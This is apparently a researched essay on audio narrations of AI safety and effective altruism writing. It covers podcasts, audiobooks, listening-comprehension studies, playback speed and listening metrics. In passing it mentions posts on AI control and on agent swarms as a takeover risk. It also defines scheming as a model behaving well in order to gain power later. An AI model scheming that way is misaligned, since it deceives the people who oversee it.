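He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. His original figures were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which come to about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

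Nearly all of this works when read aloud. Each premise is an ordinary sentence, Carlsmith takes them one at a time, and the only mathematics is a multiplication. A listener who drifts off during the second premise can still follow the fourth. Some of Bostrom's papers also work well in audio. In "The Unilateralist's Curse" he and two co-authors show that if many well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone, someone will take it too often. The section on their model takes up a minute and a half of a 41-minute recording, and the rest is mainly discussion.

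Proofs are harder to follow in audio because each line depends on earlier ones. A reader keeps looking back to check what a symbol meant, and a listener would have to rewind every few seconds to do the same. Audio also leaves out figures and the evidence they contain. BlueDot's feed has a 31-minute reading of "Feature Visualization", an article about producing pictures of what individual parts of a neural network respond to. Listeners learn how researchers make the pictures and what can go wrong, but they don't see any of them.

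Recordings of some of the most visual papers contain only a small part of the text. The recording of "Towards Monosemanticity", in which Anthropic researchers pulled interpretable features out of a small language model, lasts 8 minutes and 53 seconds, enough for about 1,300 words of a paper many times longer. A report on foundation models (large AI models adaptable to many tasks) runs to over 200 pages, but its recording lasts less than 16 minutes. These are presumably the extracts that BlueDot assigned to students. Nothing in the episode titles indicates this, so someone who finds the podcast without the course may believe they have heard the whole paper.

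### Listening to a summary instead

BlueDot often recorded a blog post about a paper instead of the paper itself. For "AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion", it recorded a 21-minute post by the paper's researchers. For a report on computing power and AI governance by nineteen people, it recorded a 27-minute summary. The researchers have already done the hard work of putting their results into sentences. However, listeners have to trust the summary because they can't inspect the experiments behind it.

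This still seems to be the usual approach. The research groups that TYPE III AUDIO was narrating in August 2026 were mainly publishing posts and newsletters. Redwood Research's recent episodes included an argument that swarms of AI agents are starting to pose an indirect risk of takeover, and a post on why the best current tests of AI models shouldn't reassure people much. No group appears to have its technical papers regularly read in full. Someone who wants to hear a particular paper can run it through a text-to-speech service, but these services have trouble with formulas and tables.

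The *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* was also devoted to research summaries for several years. Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, read aloud a regular email newsletter about recent alignment papers, most of it written by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. One episode, still listed by the podcast statistics service Chartable, has Shah's account of a draft of Carlsmith's report, for listeners who don't want to hear the full three hours.

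The newsletter had 2,443 email subscribers by 2021, according to *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (Shah, 2021). Many of Shah's early summaries worked like advertisements, giving the problem and the result so that readers could decide whether to open the paper. Over time he wrote more explanations, with examples and definitions of jargon, so that people could learn the main ideas without opening it. This change suited listeners, who are less likely to open a paper while doing chores.

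Shah warned that he picked papers partly because they fitted his own understanding of alignment, and that other researchers would probably have chosen quite a different set. He asked people not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of anyone's work. He chose what would be useful for other alignment researchers to know, so the newsletter wasn't really for beginners.

The final episode, from 21 July 2022, shows how much harder it is to skip in audio. Shah was summarising a DeepMind paper about how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power, C, between a bigger model and training on more text. Suppose the best model size grows in proportion to Cᵃ and the best amount of text in proportion to Cᵇ. The computing power needed is proportional to the model size times the amount of text, so a and b must add up to 1. The DeepMind researchers found that both were close to 0.5, so a developer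 with ten times the computing power should increase both the model size and the amount of text about 3.2 times (the square root of ten). An earlier paper had put a at 0.74 and b at 0.26, which would mean a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text.

Just before this calculation, Shah wrote, "You can safely skip to the opinion at this point." A reader can spot the labelled opinion on the page, but a listener has to guess how far to jump. The episode lasts nearly 17 minutes, about the time needed to read the full text aloud, so Miles apparently included the calculation.

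The *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* stopped after 100 episodes, but people still find it. Almost four years after its last episode, it reached 45th place in Apple's British chart for technology news on 16 February 2026 and 51st on 1 May. Both times it slid down the chart over the next two days. Entering a national chart for such a narrow category probably doesn't take many listeners.

### Free recordings of very long books

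The best-known free audiobook in this community is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's novel about a Harry with a scientific education. Eneasz Brodski produced it as a podcast, with volunteers voicing many of the characters. The novel has roughly 660,000 words, which would take over 70 hours to read aloud at an ordinary pace.

A publisher would probably not have made this audiobook. J.K. Rowling's characters are under copyright, so nobody could sell it without permission, and few companies would spend that long recording something they had to give away. Brodski only needed enough people who loved the book. Listeners who dislike the result have no commercial edition to buy instead.

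Yudkowsky's other huge work is the Sequences, the essays on human reasoning that attracted many of LessWrong's first readers. MIRI collected them as an e-book in 2015. Castify had sold audio versions of some of them years earlier, and there is now an audiobook. Walker, who posts on LessWrong as Solenoid, called it "a pretty staggering achievement". He lists the audiobook under other people's work in his own list of narrations, though he did record many LessWrong essays, and kuira, the commenter who listens for eight hours a day, credited him with readings of the Sequences.

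Both works are essentially finished, so a volunteer can spend years recording one without worrying that the text will change. They appeal mainly to people who already know Yudkowsky's writing or have a friend who does, and someone browsing an audiobook shop is unlikely to come across either.

### Audiobooks from publishers

For commercial books about AI risk, the author's contract either gives the publisher the audio rights or lets the author sell them separately. Whoever holds exclusive audio rights can stop others from releasing a reading, including fans who would do it for free. The company that makes the recording normally owns the copyright in it, while the author keeps the copyright in the text.

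This helps explain why Radio Bostrom has dozens of Bostrom's papers but only an advertisement for *Deep Utopia*. The papers are free on his website, and his permission was enough. BlueDot's feed does contain a 17-minute reading from *Superintelligence*, on why agents with very different goals would tend to want things like survival and resources. It is unclear whether BlueDot had the publisher's permission.

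Four of the main commercial audiobooks are:

| Book | Author | Narrator | Length | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Nick Bostrom | Napoleon Ryan | about 14 h | 2014 |
| *Human Compatible* | Stuart Russell | Raphael Corkhill | about 11½ h | 2019 |
| *The Alignment Problem* | Brian Christian | Brian Christian | about 13½ h | 2020 |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Rafe Beckley | 6 h 19 min | 2025 |

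Of these authors, only Christian reads his own book. The other publishers hired professional narrators, although Yudkowsky and Soares both speak in public about AI risk and many listeners would have recognised their voices. AudioFile's reviewer thought Beckley's calm reading of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was a good counterpoint to its alarming message. An angrier reading by either author might have been more tiring over six hours.

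Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out as an audiobook on 16 September 2025, the same day as the print edition. Hachette sells it in the United States for $24.99, $10 more than the e-book and $5 less than the hardcover. Penguin publishes the book in Britain and uses the same reading, by Beckley.

No reliable audio sales figure seems to be public for any of the four. The closest substitute for Yudkowsky and Soares's book is its ranking on the New York Times bestseller lists. *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a LessWrong post, reports that the book was seventh in combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth in hardcover nonfiction. Neither list counts audiobooks, which have their own list. Before publication, *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had encouraged people to help the book onto bestseller lists and included the audio version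 among the options, but audio orders couldn't have contributed to either ranking.

Audible's ratings come from listeners. One listing for Yudkowsky and Soares's audiobook, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows 1,013 ratings, while the Canadian page shows 23, probably because Audible counts ratings separately for each country's shop. Most people who finish an audiobook never rate it, so the audience must be larger than a thousand or so, but how much larger is unknown.

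### Choosing between a course, a paper and a book

| | Who selects the text | Who pays | How long it stays current | Who it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course readings | Course organisers | The course provider | Until the curriculum changes | Newcomers |
| Papers and reports | Authors, their admirers or research groups | Grants, or the group itself | Years for philosophy, much less for news and experiments | People who already follow the field |
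| Free audiobooks | Volunteers | Mostly the volunteers, with their time | Many years | Existing fans |
| Commercial audiobooks | Publishers | Buyers | Years, although examples date | The general public |

Some recordings stay relevant much longer than others. Shah's newsletter had a nearly six-minute episode on 5 July 2022 that was mostly job advertisements and other announcements, including a job at OpenAI with a deadline eight days later. BlueDot's feed still has a paper about prompting a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI withdrew long ago, though the idea of breaking a hard problem into easier steps has stayed relevant longer than the model. Bostrom's chapter on why AI systems might seek resources hardly depends on any particular model, which is one reason BlueDot could still use it a decade later.

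A commercial audiobook has the best chance of reaching someone who has never heard of LessWrong. It is sold in the same shop as everything else they listen to, a publisher has paid to promote it, and they can follow it without knowing the jargon. But it costs money, and it usually gives one side of the argument at length.

A course is better at presenting opposing views. BlueDot's free feed has Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", an hour-long list of reasons to expect disaster, and Paul Christiano's 42-minute reply about where he agrees and disagrees. Together they take less than a third as long as Yudkowsky and Soares's audiobook. Listeners have to know that one replies to the other, because the feed, which once followed a weekly curriculum, now mixes them with readings on vaccines and ultraviolet lamps.

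## How well people follow and remember arguments by ear

On average, people understand a text about as well when they hear it as when they read it. But readers do better than listeners at inferring things the text doesn't state, which following an argument often requires.

*Listening Ears or Reading Eyes* (Clinton-Lisell, 2021) combined 46 studies with 4,687 participants. It measured the gap between readers' and listeners' average scores in standard deviations, an effect size called g. Overall, readers scored higher by g = 0.07, which could easily be due to chance. There was no difference on questions about what the text literally said. On questions that required an inference, g was 0.36, so the average reader did better than about 64% of listeners.

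Readers who set their own pace also had a small advantage over listeners (g = 0.13), but it was barely statistically significant. When the experimenters set the pace, listeners scored higher, but this too may have been chance. People always read forum posts at their own pace, so the first comparison is the relevant one.

In *Text Comprehension Across Print and Audio*, Singh (2023) had 130 undergraduates work through texts in print and audio. They did equally well in both on recall and inference, but better in print on the item about the text's main idea. The inference result conflicts with Clinton-Lisell's, but the study isn't much more encouraging about audio, since someone who remembers the details of an argument but misses its point hasn't followed it.

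### An experiment with Azure's voice

*Parallel Corpus Analysis of Text and Audio Comprehension* (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people understood short health texts by reading and by listening. Of 487 online workers, 274 read the texts and 213 heard them in the default American male voice of Microsoft's Azure, a service the forums' narrations have also used. Everyone answered two multiple-choice and two true-or-false questions about each text.

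| Source of the text | Average length | Correct after reading | Correct after listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical journal articles | 237 words | 76% | 58% |
| Plain-language summaries of research | 205 words | 72% | 69% |
| WebMD, a health website | 595 words | 75% | 55% |
| Instructions for patients | 961 words | 86% | 66% |

These gaps are much larger than Clinton-Lisell's average would suggest. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that audio can suit easier content, but their scores don't support this well. WebMD and the patient instructions were among the easier sources, and listeners did 20 points worse on both. The difference in how hard people thought the texts were was smaller for the easier sources, so listeners may not notice how much they have missed.

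The exact figures are questionable. Listeners who spoke only English at home averaged 28%, less than they would have got by guessing, since half the questions were true-or-false. Some of these workers probably weren't listening at all. The experiment also had no human narrator, so it can't separate the effect of listening from the effect of the voice.

*PAIGE* (Do, Shafqat and colleagues, 2024) tested longer material. 180 American college students spent 11 minutes with either a textbook chapter or an AI-generated podcast about it, then took a ten-question quiz. Students who heard the standard podcast did about as well as readers in philosophy (5.85 against 5.95) and psychology (4.75 against 4.80), but worse in American government (6.10 against 7.15). Students found the podcasts more appealing than the textbook chapters in all three subjects, so enjoyment is a poor guide to how much people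 learn. The podcasts recast the chapters as conversations between a host and a guest, so these results are weaker evidence about narrations that keep the author's words.

### Whether written prose suits the ear

*Listenability of Synthetic Speech* (Hjuler, Tran and Sitbon, 2026) found that transcribed speech was harder to follow in a synthetic voice than text written to be read, as forum posts are. Its 47 participants heard short clips taken from Wikipedia, its simplified English edition, text written by an AI model, and transcripts of Australian talk radio. On a scale from 1 to 100, they rated the mental effort at 63 for the radio clips and between 25 and 29 for the other three sources. They also remembered less of the radio clips than of standard Wikipedia (79% against 94%).

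The comparison put the radio clips at a disadvantage because they were more than twice as long, had several speakers and contained run-on sentences that the software handled poorly. Still, ordinary Wikipedia prose took no more effort than the simplified kind. That is mildly encouraging for a service that reads posts nearly word for word. However, a Wikipedia clip of about 60 words lasts less than half a minute, so listeners have little time to get lost.

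The type of writing matters more. According to the meta-analysis *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts*, people understand and remember stories better than explanatory writing (g = 0.55), and the advantage is about as large for listeners as for readers. A listener who has no trouble with a short story from the LessWrong feed may therefore understand and remember noticeably less of an essay on AI control.

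### What a listener can't do

Suppose a post defines "scheming" in its third minute as an AI model behaving well in order to gain power later. Half an hour later, it argues that a particular test can't detect scheming. Someone who has started to think of scheming as any kind of lying can scroll back and check in a few seconds if they are reading, but a listener has to notice the confusion, stop, and guess where the definition was. Chapter markers help only if the listener remembers which section contained the definition, and few people will go back to look for it while washing dishes.

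Links pose a similar problem. When a post cites an experiment, a reader can follow the link and see whether the researchers tested one model or twenty, while a listener who plans to look it up later has to take the citation on trust until then. Listeners may trust authors more than they would when reading, because checking is inconvenient.

The lack of figures in audio also matters. In four experiments reported in *The Effect of Playback Speed and Distractions*, Chen, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that seeing slides or the instructor could help people learn, especially at faster speeds.

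### Playback at 1.5 to 3 times normal speed

Speeding up recordings is common, at least among students. Writing on ScienceAlert, the cognitive scientist Marcus Pearce cites a Californian survey in which 89% of students changed the playback speed of online lectures. He also describes a meta-analysis of 24 experiments with lecture videos. On a test with an average score of 75% and a standard deviation of 20 points, playing the lecture at 1.5 times normal speed would lower the average score by about 2 points, and playing it at 2.5 times would lower it by about 17. On the same test, Clinton-Lisell's gap for inference questions would be about 7 points.

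The evidence on double speed conflicts. The meta-analysis found a moderate to large loss at 2x and above. But Murphy, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in double time*, found hardly any loss up to 2x on tests given immediately or a week later. They found a decline only above 2x. Chen and colleagues, who included recordings without video, found no loss even at 2.5x, though they advise against going above 2x.

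Some of the disagreement may be about what "double speed" means. Ergin, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring naturalistic speech comprehension in real time*, used an audiobook read at 196 words a minute, so 2x was 389. TYPE III AUDIO's forum narrations usually run at 9,000 words an hour, or 150 a minute, so 2x is only 300. At 3x they would reach 450, still slower than the audiobook's 525 words a minute at the setting Ergin and colleagues call 3x.

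Twenty-two listeners moved a slider to show how much they were understanding. Their ratings fell as the speed rose, and more steeply after 3x. But the clips came from a novel and lasted half a minute or less, so this is weak evidence that someone could follow an alignment post at 3x.

Playing a 40-minute episode at 1.5x saves over 13 minutes with very little loss of comprehension. Going from 2x to 2.5x saves only another four minutes, and by Pearce's figures the loss of comprehension at 2.5x is serious.

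Playback speed may also affect whether people believe what they hear. In *Effects of Playback Speed on Eye Movement Behavior During News Viewing*, people who watched news at normal speed rated its credibility at 8.74 out of 10, while those who watched at 2x rated it at 7.03. Ratings of their own understanding also fell, from 8.59 to 6.10. The viewers may have trusted the news less because they couldn't follow it. If so, listeners might find an argument for an unfamiliar conclusion more convincing at a slower speed.

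*The effect of video playback speed on learning and mind wandering* (2023) reports that older adults generally did worse on tests after watching at faster speeds, while younger adults did not. Faster playback also seemed to reduce mind-wandering, which might explain why the younger adults' scores fell so little.

### Listening while doing something else

Much of the appeal of a podcast is that people can listen while they cook, drive or clean, but the experiments provide little evidence about listening this way. Chen and colleagues interrupted people with phone calls, text messages and email notifications, which didn't lower their test scores at either 1x or 2x speed. But driving in traffic takes a varying amount of attention for the whole journey, whereas a notification takes it only for a moment. A dull chore like folding laundry might interfere less than either.

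Singh recorded the undergraduates' screens and noted when they ate, fidgeted or did something else unrelated to the task. Singh classed the listeners as persistently attentive, inconsistently attentive or inattentive. So some students didn't keep listening, even though they knew a researcher was recording them and they had nothing else to do.

Listeners lose more than readers when their attention lapses. Readers whose minds wander often stop moving down the page, or notice that they have taken in nothing and go back, but a recording keeps playing. At 150 words a minute, someone who spends 40 seconds finding the right motorway exit misses 100 words, which may be an entire premise of the argument.

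Whether this matters depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Someone who hears a post while washing up and remembers half of it gains something if they would never have read it. But they lose something if they would have read it properly that evening and now don't bother because they feel they already know it. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by comparing test scores.

### Synthetic and human voices

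Old experiments on synthetic speech aren't much use here, because the voices were much worse than today's. *The impact of perceived human and computer interaction on collaborative learning* (2026) notes that people may have remembered less from older systems, but that the best research systems are now almost indistinguishable from human speech.

Del-Có González, Matveeva and Vikhrova (2026), in *The Psychology of Voice in Digital Education*, still found that students who heard a professional actress or an untrained native speaker remembered significantly more than those who heard a synthetic voice. They played a six-minute educational text of about 800 words to 214 students at two Moscow universities, then asked nine multiple-choice questions.

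However, the researchers chose a synthetic voice that was clear but lacked expressive variation in pitch and rhythm, so they may have measured the effect of a flat delivery. They also tested students in groups of 10 to 15 and assigned one voice to each group. Each voice had only about six groups, so noise or tiredness in a single group could have affected a large part of the result.

*Potential of Synthetic Voice in Multilingual Educational Environments* (Eder and Hayashi, 2025) reports a small trial in which the type of synthetic voice made a large difference to students' ratings. Thirty-two students rated three versions of a lecture video. Averaged over naturalness, human-likeness, ease of understanding and willingness to listen again, the lecturer's own voice scored 4.19 out of 5, an AI clone of it 3.97, and a standard text-to-speech voice 3.19. The ten students who watched in English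 found the clone easier to understand than the original, perhaps because the lecturer was a native speaker of Japanese. The trial did not test what the students had learned.

A good synthetic voice probably makes arguments only slightly harder to follow and remember, but a monotonous one may make them harder still. That counts against the flatter voice TYPE III AUDIO kept after its December 2024 vote, at least for people who listen at normal speed.

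### How far this applies to a 40-minute argument

A 40-minute narration has about 6,000 words, six times the average length of the longest health texts and about 100 times the length of a Wikipedia clip. The textbook podcasts lasted only 11 minutes. None of these experiments tested whether listeners could connect a conclusion to a definition they had heard half an hour earlier, or whether a synthetic voice becomes tiring over that time.

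The listeners also differ. Most of the experiments used students or paid online workers, who didn't choose the text. Do and colleagues excluded students who had taken the course. A LessWrong subscriber has chosen the feed, often knows the jargon and may have read earlier posts on the same dispute. Subscribers can also pause, rewind or stop listening, and they aren't tested afterwards.

These differences work in opposite directions, so the effect sizes can't be applied directly. The experiments are good evidence that people can take in the facts of a short text by ear, but weak evidence about how well they follow long arguments. Listeners have more chances to lose track in a long argument, and their disadvantage on inferences is more likely to grow with length than to shrink. An attentive listener will probably learn what the author thinks and roughly why, but reading is the better choice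 for judging whether the argument works.

### People who can't easily read the page

These comparisons all assume that the listener could have read the text instead. Some listeners can't, or can do so only with a lot of effort. The evidence from the forums is individual comments, which show that such listeners exist but not how many there are.

The LessWrong user with failing eyesight who commented on the announcement by peterhartree and colleagues had already tried converting web pages to audio with an existing service, and had run into many of the problems that the new narrations were meant to fix. They had been wondering why they still couldn't easily listen to everything they found online. Another commenter now prefers to hear nonfiction articles and listens to a lot of synthetic speech. The EA Forum user who can listen for far longer than they can read said that scanning words takes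 active focus, while understanding them is easy.

*A meta-analytic review of comprehension deficits in students with dyslexia* (Georgiou, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) combined 76 studies and found that people with dyslexia were far behind others of their age in reading comprehension (g = 1.43). That gap would put the average person with dyslexia below about 92% of their peers. They also did significantly worse at listening comprehension, so although audio spares them the work of recognising printed words, it may not remove all of their difficulty with comprehension.

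The player on a forum page lets people listen while they read, but this doesn't seem to improve comprehension much over reading alone. Clinton-Lisell (2023), in *Does Reading while Listening to Text Improve Comprehension Compared to Reading Only?*, found no reliable benefit when people could read at their own pace (g = 0.06). Listening while reading might help struggling readers, but there were too few studies to tell.

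One small experiment, *The effect of audio-support on strategy, time, and performance on reading comprehension*, added audio to texts for secondary school students. Students with dyslexia scored almost the same with audio as without it (0.55 against 0.56 out of 1 on open-ended questions) and spent longer on the text (3.1 minutes against 2.2). But a two-minute text doesn't test whether someone can keep going for hours, which is what the forum commenters described.

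Listeners who can't see the page well most need good scripts. A note to see the original text for a table or formula is a minor nuisance to a commuter, who can look later, but someone losing their sight may be listening to avoid reading that text.

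## How much is listened to and whose writing gains reach

In October 2023, TYPE III AUDIO estimated that people had spent about 26,000 hours listening to its work in its first year. This appears to be the latest public listening total for these narrations. It is partly a guess, because publishers can't see most of what happens in a podcast app.

### What a download and a play measure

A podcast publisher can count how often apps download an episode, but usually can't tell whether anyone plays it. Most podcast files go to devices that don't or can't report what people hear, according to the advertising trade body IAB (2017). Under the IAB's later counting rules, summarised in Triton Digital's *Podcast Metrics Explained*, a download counts only if it includes at least one minute of the episode and doesn't come from a bot. Requests for the same episode from the same internet address and app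 on the same day count once. So someone who downloads an episode on a phone and a laptop usually counts twice, while two colleagues who use the same app on an office network may count once.

Many downloads happen automatically. Triton Digital notes that some people collect several episodes and then unsubscribe without hearing them all. Most apps stop fetching new episodes when they detect that someone has stopped listening, which limits the overcount. *Listen Time Calculation*, a guide from the podcast statistics service OP3, treats downloads as an upper bound on plays. OP3 can estimate listening time from eight apps that let people send podcasters a small payment every minute, but only for listeners who choose to pay.

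A player on a web page can record much more. The one that TYPE III AUDIO supplies to the forums reports these events:

| Event | When the player reports it |
|---|---|
| Play | Playback starts |
| Continued listening | Playback runs for 30 seconds without interruption |
| Reached minute | Playback reaches minute 5, 10, 15 and so on |
| Reached percentage | Playback reaches 25%, 50% or 75% |
| Completed episode | Playback reaches about 95% for the first time |

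A play may last only two seconds. A completed episode is better evidence of listening, although someone who skips to the conclusion could presumably register a completion without hearing the middle. Each report includes the playback speed and whether the narration is human or AI, so the company can compare how many people finish each kind.

The website's own count omits visitors whose privacy settings block its analytics service. The company gets a separate count from the player, unless the website opts out. Neither count includes people who listen in a podcast app.

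### The estimate for late 2022

In the last three months of 2022, TYPE III AUDIO released 52 narrations and counted more than 40,000 downloads. To turn these into listening time, it assumed that an average episode lasted half an hour and that people heard half of the downloaded episodes in full:

40,000 downloads × 0.5 hours × 0.5 = 10,000 hours

In September 2023 the company cut its estimate from more than 10,000 hours to more than 5,000. It didn't explain why, but its other figures rule out some possible reasons.

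Episode length is unlikely to explain the cut. The 52 narrations total 31.5 hours, an average of 36 minutes each, so correcting the assumed length would have raised the estimate to about 12,100 hours. Length could be the reason only if people mostly downloaded the shortest episodes. Duplicate or automated downloads could also have inflated the download count, but the company left it at 40,000.

The most likely reason is the share of episodes that people heard in full, which the company had called "pretty uncertain" from the start. With half-hour episodes, lowering the share from 50% to 25% gives 5,000 hours. With 36-minute episodes, the share would have to be about 21% to reach the same total.

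Trinity Audio, which supplies audio to more than 100 publishers, put the completion rate for that audio at 48.87% in its *2021 State of Audio AI Consumption Report*. The company was promoting its own product, and the rate covers only people who had started listening, so applying it to all downloads could overestimate the share that people finish. If people play half of the episodes they download and finish half of those, they finish only a quarter of all downloads.

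The revised estimate is seven and a half minutes of listening per download, equivalent to about 160 complete hearings of each narration. The average narration had about 770 downloads, so a download count alone can make an audience look almost five times as large.

### Where the 26,000 hours came from

TYPE III AUDIO also broke down its first-year estimate by client. Four clients account for nearly all of it:

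| Client | What the company had narrated | Listening time by October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | A career guide and about five key articles | 15,000 hours |
| LessWrong | About 30 curated posts and all new posts since July | 5,500 hours |
| EA Forum | About 30 curated posts, all new posts since June and about 1,000 older ones | 3,000 hours |
| AI Safety Fundamentals | About 80 course readings | 2,000 hours |

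The careers nonprofit's narrations received almost twice as much listening time as those of the two forums combined, from far fewer texts. The nonprofit released them on its website and in its podcast, so they reached people who already subscribed for its interviews.

AI narrations made up about four fifths of the audio but only about 10% of listening time. An hour of human narration received nearly 200 hours of listening on average, while an hour of AI narration received about five. These figures are very weak evidence of which voice people preferred, because the human narrations had an eight-month head start and included those on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The AI service also narrated posts that nobody had selected.

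The company's total cost was about $12 per hour of listening. Hartree judged this acceptable because many projects in effective altruism will pay $1 to $10 for an additional hour of someone's attention, and up to $20 for the best material. He expected AI narration to become much cheaper per hour, with 20,000 to 200,000 hours of listening over the following two years, or 27 to 274 hours a day. In September 2023, people were listening to about 130 hours a day across all the company's narrations.

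### What the forums have reported since

No public figure shows where in that range the AI narrations ended up. The first-year review was still the newest post on TYPE III AUDIO's blog in May 2024, and the forums' own reports mostly cover website visits.

Lightcone Infrastructure's late 2024 fundraising post, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, reports about 20 million additional unique visitors and 70 million additional post visits to LessWrong since 2017. The following year's fundraising post reports almost twice as many users in 2025 as in previous years and about 65% more sessions and page views. Neither post gives a listening total in its account of LessWrong.

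CEA's *EA Forum update (June 2025)* (2025) reports that the forum's usage had stabilised, again without a figure for audio. A commenter there estimated that people were spending about 240 hours a day on the site. People had listened to 3,000 hours of EA Forum audio by October 2023, ten months after the forum's official podcast began. That averages about 10 hours a day, or 4% of the commenter's figure. The two figures are from different years, and daily listening was probably rising, since most of the narrations came out in the last four of those ten months. Still, the comparison suggests that listening was a small addition to reading.

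*Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey* (Sarah, 2024) reports answers from 609 people about how useful the forum was and whether it had changed their thinking, jobs or donations. The published results include no question about audio, so they don't show how many people listen, though Sarah says the post leaves out some relevant data. The forum team ran an updated survey in August 2024, but it is unclear whether its results are public.

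CEA counts forum users as committed if they read at least 20 posts and also wrote a post or comment. There were 1,809 in 2024 and 1,798 in 2025. Someone who heard 200 narrations in a podcast app and never opened the website wouldn't be counted.

### Nonlinear's case for audio

Nonlinear justified launching its library by arguing that research rarely has any impact if nobody reads it, and that getting more people to read existing research can be much cheaper than producing more. It illustrated this with numbers it called purely hypothetical.

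Suppose a researcher spends 100 hours on a report that is relevant to 1,000 of the 10,000 people in effective altruism. Each relevant person who reads it does $1,000 worth of good as a result. The report gets 500 views on the EA Forum, but it is long, so only 100 people finish it. The researcher then spends an hour posting links in Facebook groups, which brings in another 100 readers. Software also converts the report to audio, and 100 more people hear it on their way to work.

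| | People reached | Value | Researcher's time | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post only | 100 | $100,000 | 100 hours | $1,000 |
| With promotion | 200 | $200,000 | 101 hours | $1,980 |
| With promotion and audio | 300 | $300,000 | 101 hours | $2,970 |

The researcher's impact per hour nearly triples, as Nonlinear said, but only half of the increase comes from audio. Without the Facebook links, audio would double the researcher's impact per hour.

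The calculation also counts each listener as a new reader. If a listener would otherwise have read the report, the audio adds nothing, and it may do harm if the person follows the argument less well by ear. One EA Forum user listened to six posts at five in the morning while walking a baby to sleep, and presumably wouldn't have read them then. A commuter who used to read on the train might have read them anyway.

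Nonlinear's example also assumes that all 100 listeners are among the 1,000 people for whom the report is relevant. Such a match is fairly plausible for readers, who chose the report by its title, but podcast subscribers receive whatever is in the feed. If the listeners were a random sample of the 10,000, only ten would be able to use the report, and the audio would add $10,000 instead of $100,000. Subscribers can skip episodes, so the real figure would probably be somewhere in between.

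Each extra person a report reaches may add less than the one before. If it persuades one employee of a foundation to fund a project, a second employee who hears it on the way to work may have nothing left to do. Listeners who miss a table or forget a qualification may also be less likely to act on what they heard.

Suppose half of the listeners wouldn't have read the report, half of those can use it, and each of these does 80% as much good as a reader. The 100 listeners are then worth 20 readers, or $20,000. Impact per hour rises from $1,980 to about $2,180, a gain of 10%.

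That is far short of tripling, but still an excellent return on an episode that cost Nonlinear about $1 to produce. Cheap, automated narration can be justified even under quite pessimistic assumptions about listeners. Paying someone hundreds of dollars to read the same report aloud would require much more confidence in those listeners.

Expecting a hundred people to finish a report was optimistic for a new podcast. In the replies to *I'd like to encourage others to also narrate/record forum posts. Any takers?*, an appeal for volunteer narrators on the EA Forum, one commenter reported that early recordings had about 15 to 20 listens each, but didn't know how many people had heard a whole episode.

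Another person replied with data from Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that published three career profiles in three formats. In the first month, July 2020, the long written versions had 62% as many downloads as the short ones, and the audio versions had 6%. The audio was hard to find at first, but it remained far less popular even after the charity made it easier to find. Someone pointed out that people look up a career profile when they need it, whereas a forum produces a continuous stream of posts, which suits a podcast better.

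Nonlinear also argued that increasing the readership of the whole EA Forum by 1% would probably achieve more than increasing one researcher's readership by 50%. This is true if the researcher accounts for less than 2% of the value people get from the forum, which must be the case for nearly all of its authors. But Nonlinear believed that a few pieces of research matter far more than the rest. Promoting one of those could achieve more than a small increase for everyone, if someone could identify it in advance.

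### Why Nonlinear closed its library

In September 2024, The Nonlinear Library announced that new episodes wouldn't have "any counterfactual impact", because both forums now had official audio channels where subscribers could get the same posts. Nonlinear had originally argued that the library was valuable because it added people to a report's audience. By that reasoning, if those people can hear the report in another feed, a second recording adds almost nothing, however many times they play it.

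"Any" was a slight exaggeration. The library had looser selection rules, so the official feeds leave out some posts it would have included, and some subscribers probably never switched. These losses were small compared with the thousands of episodes both services would otherwise have kept duplicating. The farewell announcement credits the library with "a ton of passive impact" but doesn't estimate how many people listened.

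The same reasoning reduces what TYPE III AUDIO can claim for its first year. It narrated many posts that Nonlinear already covered, so some of the 8,500 hours for the two forums must have come from people who would otherwise have heard Nonlinear's version. Those listeners may have got better narrations, but not more listening time. The 80,000 Hours career guide wasn't a forum post, so its listeners are less likely to have switched from Nonlinear's library.

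### Whether listening changed people's habits

Three months after Nonlinear's launch, a listener wrote that the library had replaced almost all of their "more vapid listening" and that they were getting through an extra 10 to 20 hours of material a week. On LessWrong, someone who listened every day told Nonlinear that listening was their preferred way to keep up with the site. Another person had used the feeds to get through all the core readings of a course on AI governance.

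Such heavy listeners must be rare, since five people listening for 15 hours a week would account for all of the EA Forum's official listening time in the ten months to October 2023. The person who reported 10 to 20 hours was using Nonlinear's feed, which covered three forums and isn't part of that total, but the comparison shows that one enthusiastic comment can be far from typical use.

Some listeners already used other software. One commenter on Nonlinear's announcement did the vast majority of their reading by listening and was always running out of good material. Another expected to keep using the Google Assistant on their phone, which read articles aloud in a voice they liked better. The library could save these people some trouble without greatly changing how much they listened to.

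Adding more episodes can also reduce how much people listen. One listener asked for a feed with only EA Forum posts because a crowded podcast app made them less likely to listen to anything. Nonlinear later created separate feeds for each forum.

Other people didn't like audio. One found Nonlinear's synthetic voice really unpleasant, and at least one regular listener stopped listening to LessWrong posts because the site switched to synthetic narration in 2023. A LessWrong user who avoids podcasts and video gave some reasons, but warned of selection bias, since they were already reading the site as text.

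That warning applies even more to the enthusiasts. People who open an announcement about a podcast are more likely to want one, and those who like it have a reason to return and thank the team. Someone who tried two episodes and forgot about them is unlikely to comment. The testimony shows that audio considerably changed some people's weeks, but not what share of listeners they are.

The value of listening also depends on what it replaces. Sarah found that many survey respondents treated the EA Forum as entertainment, often in place of social media or other casual reading and listening. If podcast listeners do the same, even a distracted half hour with a post may be an improvement. The "vapid listening" comment fits this, though it is only one person describing their own habits.

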